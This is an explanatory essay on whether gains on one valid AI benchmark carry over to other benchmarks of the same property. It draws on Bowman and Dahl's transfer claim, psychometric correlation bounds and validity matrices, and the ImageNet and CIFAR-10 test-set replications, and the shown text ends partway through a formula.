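# Whether AI evaluation results transfer across valid benchmarks of the same property

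## The claim and its origin in criticism of language benchmarks

Researchers compare AI models mostly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The people who run one almost always care about a target property more than the particular items, such as how well a model reads, reasons or translates, or how closely its inner workings resemble a human brain's. Many target properties have several benchmarks, built by different teams, each with its own items, format and scoring rule. Anyone who treats a gain on one of these benchmarks as progress assumes that the gain would also appear on the others.

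In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) wrote that a clear improvement on a fully valid benchmark should bring similar gains on "*any* other valid and reasonable evaluation data" (emphasis in original) that covers the same task and language domain. They presented this as a consequence of what validity means and did not test it experimentally.

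A benchmark is valid to the degree that a score on it supports the conclusion people draw from it. Bowman and Dahl use "task" to mean a language skill that a model should show in a given input-output format, independent of any dataset. A benchmark combines a task with a kind of text, a specific dataset and a metric. In their example, Cosmos, the task is answering multiple-choice questions about a passage, and the benchmark measures accuracy on one sample of passages and questions from English personal narratives. Suppose another team collected its own English personal stories and wrote its own multiple-choice questions about them. Under the claim, if both datasets are valid, a model that clearly improves on Cosmos should improve about as much on the new one. The claim does not cover news articles, which are another domain, or free-text answers, which are another task.

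The word "reasonable" has its own footnote. For any model that makes at least one mistake on a test, someone could build a new benchmark from only the items it got wrong. Every item could be correct and on topic, and the model would score zero. Without some limit on what counts as a reasonable test, the claim about "any other" test is therefore false for every imperfect model. Bowman and Dahl did not define that limit.

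### What had gone wrong with the tests

The paper responded to language benchmarks on which systems had quickly reached very high scores. GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, combines nine English language-understanding datasets into one average score. By early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for human non-experts, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues reported in *SuperGLUE* (2019). However, on GLUE's diagnostic set, which experts had written to test particular features of meaning such as double negation, systems reached only 0.42 and people 0.80, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues, including Bowman, assembled eight harder tasks as SuperGLUE. Less than two years later Bowman and Dahl counted all eight as effectively saturated, meaning that the best systems scored so near the attainable maximum that the tasks could hardly distinguish a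 better one.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes in detail one way a system can beat people on the average and fail on the diagnostics. It covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, and focuses on MNLI, the large inference dataset within GLUE. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were learning to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support this shortcut and only 261 contradict it. They therefore generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, half of which the shortcut gets wrong, and tested four models that did well on MNLI. On the half where the shortcut fails, accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, where guessing would give 50. BERT, then a leading model, never recognised that a sentence like "The judge called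 the lawyer" leaves open whether the lawyer called the judge.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed a practice from software engineering and wrote batches of simple test cases, one batch per behaviour. One of their tasks was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. BERT reached 91.1 per cent accuracy on the standard dataset, and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 91.3. Despite these similar scores, the two models showed quite different skills on the simple cases. BERT always judged a question about someone's life before becoming an agent to be a duplicate of one about their life afterwards, and RoBERTa never made this mistake. On pairs that contrast "is" with "used to be", BERT failed 61.8 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 96.8 per cent.

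These failures show that models can score well on MNLI and the Quora dataset without the skill being tested, so nobody should expect gains on those datasets to carry over. The failures do not refute Bowman and Dahl, because a template set aimed at one weakness is not, in their sense, a valid test of the whole task. Bowman and Dahl valued such sets for diagnosis, but warned that experts who write test items tend to favour the phenomena that experts already study.

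Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for a benchmark, and believed that no existing one for a difficult, broad language task met them all:

- Validity: good performance on the benchmark should imply robust performance on the task within the chosen domain.
- Reliable annotation: the answer key should be correct, and should allow for items on which reasonable people differ. (Does "Ed ate a burrito" entail "Ed ate a sandwich"?)
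- Statistical power: the test should have enough items to detect any difference that matters. Telling 80 from 81 per cent accuracy takes a few thousand items. Telling 98 from 98.1 takes about a hundred times as many.
- Social bias: the benchmark should expose harmful biases in a system and should not reward them.

The transfer claim belongs to the first of these. Bowman and Dahl admitted that they could not fully formalise validity and knew of no simple test for it, but they named three minimum requirements. The items must reflect the full range of linguistic variation that people use in the domain. The dataset must have a plausible way to test every language behaviour that the task calls for. It must also be free enough of accidental clues that a system can come near human scores only by showing those behaviours. Evidence from McCoy and colleagues indicates that MNLI fails the third requirement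 outright.

These are minimum conditions, while the claim is about benchmarks that fully meet the standard, which makes it hard to test. When a clear gain on one benchmark doesn't appear on another, a defender can always answer that one of the two was not valid or not reasonable. That may well be true, but unless someone decides which benchmarks count as valid before seeing the results, no result could count against the claim.

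### Tests aimed at a model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl were partly arguing against adversarial filtering, a popular remedy for benchmark saturation. A test builder runs a reference model on a large pool of candidate items and keeps the ones the model gets wrong, so the resulting test is certain to be hard for current models. The footnote's absurd benchmark, made only of a model's own errors, is an extreme case of this procedure.

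Their main objection is that filtering gives researchers an incentive to build models that differ from the reference model, even if they are no better. If a reference model and a new model each make 100 mistakes on a pool of 1,000 items, but on different items, they are equally accurate. On a test made up of only the reference model's mistakes, however, the reference model scores zero and the new model scores 100 per cent. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a researcher could climb the ranking this way by training a model on text that the reference model never saw. Filtering also removes items that the reference model already handles well, including some that test skills the task plainly needs. The remaining items therefore cover less of the language, which makes the first minimum condition harder to meet. Bowman and Dahl concluded that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient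 for a useful benchmark.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued the other side in *Dynabench*. Dynabench is a web platform on which people write examples to fool a model while it responds live, and other people check that the examples are fair. Developers then train a stronger model, often adding the new examples to its training data, and the next round begins. Across the four initial tasks, the share of examples that fooled the model and passed the human check ranged from 33 per cent for language inference to 44 per cent for hate speech detection. On earlier inference data collected by the same kind of procedure, models that scored above 90 per cent on the standard datasets could not exceed 50 per cent in the later rounds. Kiela and colleagues favoured this method because static tests quickly stop being useful, and because the worst case matters more than the average one for a system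 that will deal with people in critical settings.

They acknowledged that the collected text may drift away from natural language. On how to account for future models that no annotator has yet tried to fool, they wrote, "Obviously, we can't". They recommended scoring models on every past round and on good static tests. They also had one piece of evidence that gains made this way carry over. After four rounds, their hate speech model scored 94 per cent on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, and beat the models in the original HateCheck paper. This is the right kind of check, although it covers only one model and one further test.

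The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. In the slides for a talk under the paper's title, Bowman called the adversarial method a promising way to spot problems in a model's behaviour, and he and Dahl could imagine periodic adversarial contests alongside ordinary benchmarks. The camps disagree about what a score should estimate. Bowman and Dahl want it to estimate performance on the cases that normally arise in a domain, while Kiela and colleagues give priority to performance on adversarial inputs. A model can improve at one without improving at the other. If both kinds of dataset are valid tests of the same task, this counts against the transfer claim, and Bowman and Dahl can keep the claim only by denying that a filtered dataset is valid.

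### What counts as the same task

Other critics were raising similar concerns, and Schlangen (2020) had nearly stated the claim already. *Targeting the Benchmark* noted that a task can be defined by a description or by a dataset, and asked when success on the dataset justifies a conclusion about the task as described. Schlangen suggested building a second dataset that implements the same description differently. At the least, the learning method that worked on the original data should work when trained afresh on the new data. More tellingly, the model already trained on the original data should do well on the new data without further training. One prediction can hold when the other fails, and Bowman and Dahl's sentence could refer to either. The difference mattered in practice because benchmarks at the time usually came with their own training sets.

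In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) placed the problem within a broader classification of evaluation failures, based on 107 survey papers from across machine learning. Problems of internal validity, such as badly tuned baselines, arise within one benchmark. Problems of external validity concern the relation between a benchmark and others that it ought to resemble. Liao and colleagues judged that the field understood those relations poorly. Research habits contributed to this, as more than 65 per cent of a sample of 103 conference papers tested their methods on three datasets or fewer.

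In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticized benchmarks meant to measure "general" language understanding or "general" vision. They argued that any dataset is finite and specific, and that the makers of GLUE and of the image collection ImageNet had chosen their contents largely by convenience, without a theory of the abilities in question. If Raji and colleagues are right, the transfer claim does not apply to such benchmarks. Bowman and Dahl had in any case limited themselves to a "specific well-posed task" in a stated language variety and topic domain.

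Even specific tasks may not be well posed. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) accused Bowman and Dahl, and Schlangen, of assuming that everyone understands a task in the same way. They asked 46 practitioners to rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines eight common language tasks. Machine translation had the highest average rating, 5.26, and natural language inference the lowest, 3.93. The survey is small, leans heavily towards academics, and records impressions of clarity because comparing people's actual definitions was not feasible. The examples from the literature are more persuasive. MNLI's creators built it because they thought natural language inference should cover many genres of text, while an older dataset, SNLI, drew its sentences from only one. Whether the two datasets test the same task therefore depends on whose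 definition one adopts. Bowman and Dahl could reply that genre belongs to the domain and not to the task, and the claim would survive, but it would cover fewer pairs of benchmarks.

### Three readings of transfer

Even with the task fixed, "the result carries over" can mean that a model gets the same score on both tests, that the tests rank models in the same order, or that a gain on one test brings a similar gain on the other. Bowman and Dahl's discussion of validity includes all three ideas. Their summary criterion, that good performance on the benchmark should mean good performance on the task, concerns the level of performance. Their section on validity starts with the order of systems, requiring that a system that scores significantly higher really be the better one. The claim itself follows and concerns improvements.

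The same-score reading is the strongest and the least plausible, because one valid test may contain harder items than another. Bowman and Dahl did not assert it. A weaker reading is that improvements should be similar on both tests, which could mean equal or proportional. If every difference between models is the same number of points on both tests, the two sets of scores differ only by a constant. If the differences are proportional, a five-point gain on one test might always correspond to a two-point gain on the other. The same-order reading is weaker still, because it requires only that both tests rank the models the same way, whatever the size of the gaps.

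Liao and colleagues drew a related distinction between two kinds of transfer. When a method that beats a baseline on one benchmark also beats it on another, they call it algorithm transfer. Their example is ResNet, an image-recognition network that beat the older VGG on ImageNet and again on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Learning problem transfer concerns all methods together. As scores on one benchmark rise over the years, scores on the other may rise in step, level off, or show no relation. A success like ResNet's is compatible with any of these patterns, so judging how well two benchmarks agree requires results from many models.

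With many models, researchers usually sum up the agreement between two tests in a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 to 1. Three are in common use. Pearson's r works on the scores themselves. For each model, take the distance from the average on each test and multiply the two distances. Add up these products, then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. The result is 1 exactly when the points lie on a rising straight line, which is the case of proportional improvements. Spearman's rho is the same calculation after replacing each score by its rank. Kendall's tau goes through the models pair by pair and counts how often the tests agree on which of the two is better:

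tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs)

Both rho and tau are rank correlations, and reach 1 whenever the order is identical, however uneven the gaps.

Here are invented accuracies, in per cent, for five models on two tests.

| Model | Test P | Test Q | Rank on P | Rank on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 86 | 62 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 84 | 73 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 75 | 55 | 4 | 4 |
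| E | 60 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

Five models make ten pairs. The tests agree on eight of them and disagree on two, A and C and B and C, because C is behind both A and B on P but ahead of both on Q. Tau is therefore (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Five models are very few, though. Of the 120 possible orders on Q, 14 would give a tau of 0.6 or more, so a random order would do so about 12 per cent of the time.

When there are no ties, Spearman's rho is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The differences here are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so S is 6 and rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Pearson's r is much higher, at 0.93, because D and E trail the others by wide margins on both tests, and those margins dominate the calculation. Tau is −1/3 among A, B and C alone, the models a leaderboard reader would be choosing between.

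Whether the results in the same table transfer depends on what is meant by transfer. The scores do not, since every model scores 11 to 24 points lower on Q than on P. The gains from E to D and from D to A transfer exactly, at 15 points each on both tests. The change from C to A is a gain of 6 points on P but a loss of 3 on Q. If each test had 1,000 items, that 6-point gain would be about four standard errors, a clear improvement by the usual standards. If Bowman and Dahl's claim is right, P and Q therefore cannot both be fully valid tests of the same task, even though their scores correlate at 0.93.

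## What validity implies about agreement between two tests

Bowman and Dahl say that fully valid benchmarks are rare, so their claim is useful in practice only if something like it also holds for good but imperfect tests. We can answer part of this question without experiments, because the theory psychologists use to measure traits they cannot observe directly sets exact limits on how far two tests of the same property can disagree.

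The simplest version treats a model's score as a sum of three parts:

score = effect of the target property + test-specific part + noise

Suppose a benchmark measures reading with multiple-choice questions. Reading ability raises a model's score, and so does skill at spotting implausible options. That skill belongs to the test-specific part of the score, because it isn't reading but would help the model again on a new batch of similar questions. Noise is whatever would come out differently on the new batch, such as lucky guesses. Reading ability is a latent variable, which means researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from scores.

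In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) writes the model for many tests and abilities at once as x = Lf + e. For each AI model, x lists the scores and f lists the abilities. L is a table of how strongly each ability affects each score, and e combines the test-specific part and the noise.

### How far two good tests can disagree

Put the property and both tests on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the property T and the two scores X1 and X2. Then

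X1 = r1·T + U1

X2 = r2·T + U2

Here r1 is the correlation between test 1 and the property, and it can serve as a measure of the test's validity. U1 is everything else in the score. It has no correlation with T, and its variance is 1 − r1². The correlation between the two tests works out as

r1·r2 + (covariance of U1 and U2)

The blog post *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* completes the derivation with a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In either direction, the covariance cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of U1 and U2. The two tests must therefore correlate at least

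r1·r2 − √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²))

and at most the same expression with a plus sign. The table works this out for pairs of equally valid tests.

| Correlation of each test with the property | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if U1 and U2 are unrelated | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
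| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

With perfect validity, U1 and U2 vanish, and both scores increase linearly with the property. The tests then rank all models in the same order, and gains on one are proportional to gains on the other. In this idealised case, Bowman and Dahl's claim is a theorem. The guarantee weakens quickly as validity falls. Two tests that each correlate 0.8 with the property, which most researchers would consider good, can correlate as little as 0.28 with each other. At 0.7, they need not correlate positively. The essay *When is correlation transitive* puts the threshold for a guaranteed positive correlation at 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) calculates the validity needed to guarantee a chosen level of agreement. To guarantee a correlation of 0.9 between two tests, both would have to correlate about 0.975 with the property.

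The worst case requires something that helps on one test and hurts on the other. Suppose one reading benchmark has a grader that favours long answers, and another accepts only an exact short answer. If wordiness is uncorrelated with reading ability, and the scores are 0.8 times reading ability plus 0.6 times wordiness on the first test and minus 0.6 times wordiness on the second, the tests correlate exactly 0.28. A column on the Good Morning America website describes a similar pattern in real data, which Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees players, those with more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but triples and home runs did not correlate positively. A plausible reason is that triples depend on speed and home runs on strength.

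Such exact opposition is unlikely between two tests chosen without regard to each other. *When is correlation transitive* also shows that correlation carries over on average for variables that are "generic" in a certain sense. If U1 and U2 are unrelated, two tests with validities of 0.8 correlate 0.64. They can still often disagree about particular models. If scores follow a normal distribution, two such tests put a random pair of models in the same order about 72 per cent of the time. For a correlation of 0.28, the figure is 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

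In practice nobody knows r1 and r2, because nobody can observe the property. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, suggested setting upper and lower limits on them. In their invented example, a creativity test correlates 0.4 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is not creativity, so at least 16 per cent (0.4 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. The test also correlates 0.6 with success on a laboratory puzzle that does call for some creativity, which tentatively puts the relevant share at 36 per cent (0.6 squared) or more. The relevant share is therefore between 36 and 84 per cent, and the test's correlation with creativity is between 0.6 and about 0.92. Two tests that each correlated 0.6 with creativity could still correlate −0.28 with each other.

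### Noise and a narrow range of models

Two tests can also appear to disagree when their lasting parts agree well. Noise in one test has no connection with anything in the other, so it adds to the spread of each set of scores and nothing to their covariance. If reliability is the share of a test's variation that is not noise, then

observed correlation = noise-free correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

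With a noise-free correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.56, or about 0.67. Reliabilities like these can easily arise. Suppose a group of models has true accuracies with a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points, and each model's chance errors are independent. On a test of 100 items, these errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points, so reliability is only 0.5. With 400 items, it is 0.8.

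Researchers who know the two tests' reliabilities can estimate how far noise accounts for a low correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Random noise cannot systematically push two tests in opposite directions, so the lowest possible correlation between them is higher when part of U1 and U2 is noise. If each test correlates 0.8 with the property and has a reliability of 0.8, the minimum rises from 0.28 to 0.48.

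The choice of models matters as well. When researchers compare only models of similar strength, the correlation falls, although nothing about the tests has changed. Each extra point on test 1 still predicts the same gain on test 2, and the models still scatter just as widely around that prediction. But now they differ less in strength, so the scatter accounts for more of the differences between them. If u is the standard deviation of test 1 scores among the selected models, divided by the standard deviation among all models, then

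restricted correlation = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

A correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.53 when the spread of scores on test 1 shrinks to 30 per cent of its former size. This formula applies when models are selected by their scores on test 1, and it assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter. If the spread in the underlying property shrinks by the same proportion instead, and both tests measure that property equally imperfectly, the correlation falls to about 0.45. Selection and noise together reduce the correlation further. The noisy tests above, with their observed correlation of 0.67, would correlate at only about 0.26 if selection narrowed the scores on test 1 to 30 per cent of their former spread. Someone choosing between the top few models on a leaderboard is comparing scores within a similarly narrow range.

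Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, warned of both effects. They considered it especially hazardous when a sample is narrow in some properties and wide in others, because the correlations are then hard to compare. For AI models, the full range is itself unclear. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the stock of models changes fast. A correlation therefore describes two tests on a particular set of models, and it may differ for another set.

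### Several properties measured by several methods

A high correlation between two tests of the same property is evidence of convergent validity, but weak evidence by itself, because both tests might also correlate with tests of other properties. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other. But if MATH correlates just as closely with a geography or history quiz, the results give no reason to infer a specifically mathematical ability. Discriminant validity is the further requirement that tests of different properties agree less than tests of the same property.

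Researchers can check both requirements together with Campbell and Fiske's matrix. Campbell and Fiske regarded every test as a combination of a property and a method, such as a questionnaire or an observer's rating, and saw that either a shared property or a shared method could make two tests correlate. To separate these effects, researchers measure several properties by each of several methods and correlate every pair of results. Campbell and Fiske's example uses invented figures for three properties and three methods. Here is the part for properties A and B and methods 1 and 2, with the reliabilities in brackets.

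| | A by method 1 | B by method 1 | A by method 2 | B by method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A by method 1 | (0.89) | | | |
| B by method 1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| A by method 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| B by method 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

They set four conditions:

- Measures of the same property by different methods should correlate well above zero. Both such figures here are 0.57.
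- These figures should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither property nor method, which are 0.22.
- They should also exceed the correlations between different properties measured by the same method. For method 1 this holds, at 0.57 against 0.51. For method 2 it fails, because A and B correlate 0.68.
- The properties should show the same pattern of relations whatever the method. In the full example, A and B are always closer to each other than either is to C.

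The gap between 0.51 and 0.22 is a method effect. A and B appear much more closely related when the same method measures both.

Campbell and Fiske found few real data sets that met all four conditions. In a study of drives in animals, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while their courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test for courtesy. Noise accounts for some of that low correlation, because the word-association test had a reliability of just 0.28. Correcting for noise raises 0.13 to about 0.27, but it also raises 0.74 to about 0.91, so the children's ratings still reflect the method more than they reflect courtesy.

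What counts as method depends on the purpose of the test. Campbell and Fiske arranged the same correlations between subtests of "social intelligence" and "mental alertness" tests in two ways. The three social subtests failed as measures of social intelligence, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 among themselves. But when Campbell and Fiske treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the properties, and social or abstract content as the method, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity. Likewise, the ability to follow a strict answer format is a nuisance in a reading benchmark but the target property in an instruction-following benchmark.

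Psychologists still use the matrix, and Marsh and colleagues have recently extended it to correlations between latent variables. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to 56 AI benchmarks. These were not designed to cross every concept with every method, so Desai and colleagues grouped them by concept and compared the average agreement within groups to that between groups.

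### Networks of predictions

The matrix grew out of a more ambitious idea, Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. They held that a property such as anxiety gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other properties and to things people can observe, so no single measure of it is the correct one. A theory of anxiety might predict that anxious students sweat more when told that they have failed an exam, that their friends rate them as tense, and that anxiety has little to do with social class. A test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores fit these predictions. Two different procedures can then measure the same thing without anyone comparing them directly. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room, though no one instrument measures both, because one theory covers the two. *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a page of Trochim's online textbook,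 presents the matrix as the practical method that the network idea lacked.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes to build such networks for language models in four steps. First, researchers would set out how the capability relates to narrower tasks and to other capabilities. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows a well-supported theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence and is associated with good working memory. Second, researchers would build benchmarks for each task. If two teams independently build good benchmarks of sequence continuation, Freiesleben requires that the scores correlate strongly, which is close to Bowman and Dahl's claim. Third, researchers would combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check it against the rest of the network.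 The score should rise with working memory, for example, and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Fourth, they would revise the benchmarks or the network wherever the two conflict.

One objection is that the theory describes people, not language models. Freiesleben replies that people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, so a human theory is a sensible place to start, but that researchers may have to revise it for language models, perhaps a good deal. Kearns notes that a model's size strongly affects its results on most tasks. Abilities that are separate in people could therefore rise together in models, and a reasoning benchmark could fail the emotional-intelligence check even if its items are sound.

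A network also helps only people who share it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not. The dispute over whether natural language inference should cover many genres of text is of this kind.

### Properties made up of their parts

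Scores on the two reading tests should correlate because reading ability produces good scores on both. Other properties are defined by combining the things measured. Doctors give a newborn baby an Apgar score by rating heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and adding up the points. The total is useful because each sign matters to the baby's condition, whether or not one underlying quantity causes all five. It would be just as useful if the signs didn't correlate.

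Two reasonable tests of a composite like this can be uncorrelated. Suppose an ability consists of four unrelated skills that count equally. One benchmark measures two of them without error, and another measures the other two. Each benchmark correlates 0.71 with the whole ability, and they correlate zero with each other, the minimum that the bound allows. If each benchmark instead covers three of the four skills, and they share two, they correlate 0.67. Tests that cover every skill can still disagree if they weight the skills differently. If an ability has two unrelated parts, and one test weights them 3 to 1 while the other weights them 1 to 3, the tests correlate 0.6. Bowman and Dahl's minimum conditions rule out tests that omit necessary skills, but do not specify how much each skill should count.

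Many AI benchmarks may be in this position. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They judged that 61.2 per cent defined their target as a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which includes recognising the user's intent and producing well-structured output. Another 36.5 per cent defined it as a single whole. These figures are approximate, since agreement was moderate on a sample that two reviewers assessed. They also do not show how many of the composites have unrelated parts, since several sub-abilities may share a cause. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to measure the parts separately, which would let others see whether two benchmarks give different results for a skill or only weight it differently.

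The same distinction applies to items within a test. Cronbach and Meehl accepted high correlations between items as evidence of validity only if the theory of the property calls for them. They warned that making a test more uniform can make it less valid. This can happen with a composite because the simplest way to raise the correlations is to drop the parts that differ.

### What disagreement and agreement can prove

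When two tests of one property disagree, and neither noise nor a narrow range of models explains it, Cronbach and Meehl saw "no way to know" from the correlation alone whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the property. Campbell and Fiske listed similar possibilities: both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the property may not be a single thing. Desai and colleagues point out that few if any AI benchmarks have gone through this kind of validation, so the comparison test may itself be invalid.

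Agreement can also mislead, because two tests may agree only because they share a flaw. In the table of bounds, the highest possible agreement is 1.00 in every row, and it would still be 1.00 for two tests with no validity. Two inference datasets that both reward the word-overlap shortcut McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI could rank models almost identically, though neither ranking would reflect inference. Researchers therefore need valid tests to find out whether a property is coherent, but they can't find out whether the tests are valid unless the property is coherent.

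Kearns hopes that many benchmarks can give a sound estimate even if each has faults, because the faults average out. This works if the faults are independent. The average of ten tests that each correlate 0.7 with the property, and share nothing else, correlates 0.95 with it. If half of the remaining variation is common to all ten, that correlation is only 0.80, and adding more tests cannot raise it above 0.81. The average correlation between the tests rises from 0.49 to about 0.75, so the tests with the shared flaw agree more but measure the property less well. For this reason Campbell and Fiske wanted methods as different from each other as possible.

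Interventions can provide evidence that correlations cannot. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, this supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, the test's validity is poor. Developers could do the same with a language model by training it on the question format alone and checking whether its performance on ordinary tasks also improves.

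A rough standard can also lead to a better one. People first judged temperature by touch, and trusted the mercury thermometer because it broadly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more consistent between observers and gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Eventually a theory of heat explained why it worked, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way". A new benchmark can replace an older one in this way only if it reveals regularities that the older one missed, and a high correlation between the two is not enough to show that it does.

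If the property itself seems to be at fault, researchers can split it, as psychologists have done with types of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl allowed this only if researchers tested the revised theory on new data. Otherwise, anyone could keep dividing a concept after seeing the results until every disagreement disappeared. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect AI benchmarks before the theory, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. That is a sensible starting assumption for now, but it doesn't establish which is at fault in any particular case.

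Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from benchmark scores, not of the benchmark itself. In their view, researchers should state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion where the evidence is weak. With suitable sampling, ImageNet scores support a conclusion about new images from the same source. A conclusion about other image-classification problems needs further assumptions and evidence for them. On this approach, validity no longer guarantees that results transfer between benchmarks, so researchers have to establish transfer for each pair.

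## Experiments that rebuild a benchmark from scratch

Researchers have come closest to building two equally valid tests of one property by repeating a benchmark's original procedure. They collect new items from the original source, give annotators the same instructions, and score existing models on the new test. Because the two tests share a method, agreement between them is only weak evidence that either measures the property. Disagreement would be more informative, because if results did not hold across two such similar tests, nobody could expect them to hold across tests that differ more.

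### ImageNet a second time

The usual version of ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For years researchers had tuned their models on the same public test images, so later models might have been fitted to those photographs. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original, and kept only pictures uploaded at about the same time as the original ones. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, saw 48 candidates per task and marked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The researchers mixed original ImageNet pictures into every task to estimate selection frequencies in the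 original test set. They then chose ten new pictures per class to match those frequencies and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

Every model did worse on the new tests, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model, PNASNet, fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. But the order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet dropped from first to third and NASNet, a close relative, rose from fourth to first, but the two were only 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied to one decimal place on the new one. Improvements were larger on the new tests, with each extra point on the old test corresponding to 1.11 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.69 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Rankings and improvements therefore transferred, but scores did not, even though the old and new tests were a nearly ideal pair.

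Recht and colleagues divided the fall in accuracy into three parts:

fall = effect of tuning on the old test + difference between the two populations of images + sampling error

Sampling error explains little of the drop in accuracy, since 10,000 pictures are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one point. To tell whether the rest came from tuning on the old pictures or from the new pictures being harder, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the old pictures, so they should have lost more points if tuning were the cause. They lost fewer, and the researchers concluded that the new pictures were harder, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that affects every model about equally.

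The selection of pictures mattered a great deal. Recht and colleagues drew two more ImageNet tests from the same pool of candidates, using pictures that more workers had marked.

| Rule for choosing the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 |

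All three tests have correct labels, and on each one, models' accuracy rises nearly linearly with their accuracy on the original test. Yet average accuracy varies by 14 points across the three tests, about the same as the gap on a single test between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. Selection frequency cannot fully explain the original drop in accuracy, because models scored almost 12 points higher on the original images than on the matched set, even though the original images had a slightly lower average frequency (0.71 versus 0.73).

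A simple model, which Recht and colleagues offered only as an illustration, shows how a change in difficulty can lower every score and keep the order. Give each AI model a skill s and each picture a difficulty. Let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

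accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

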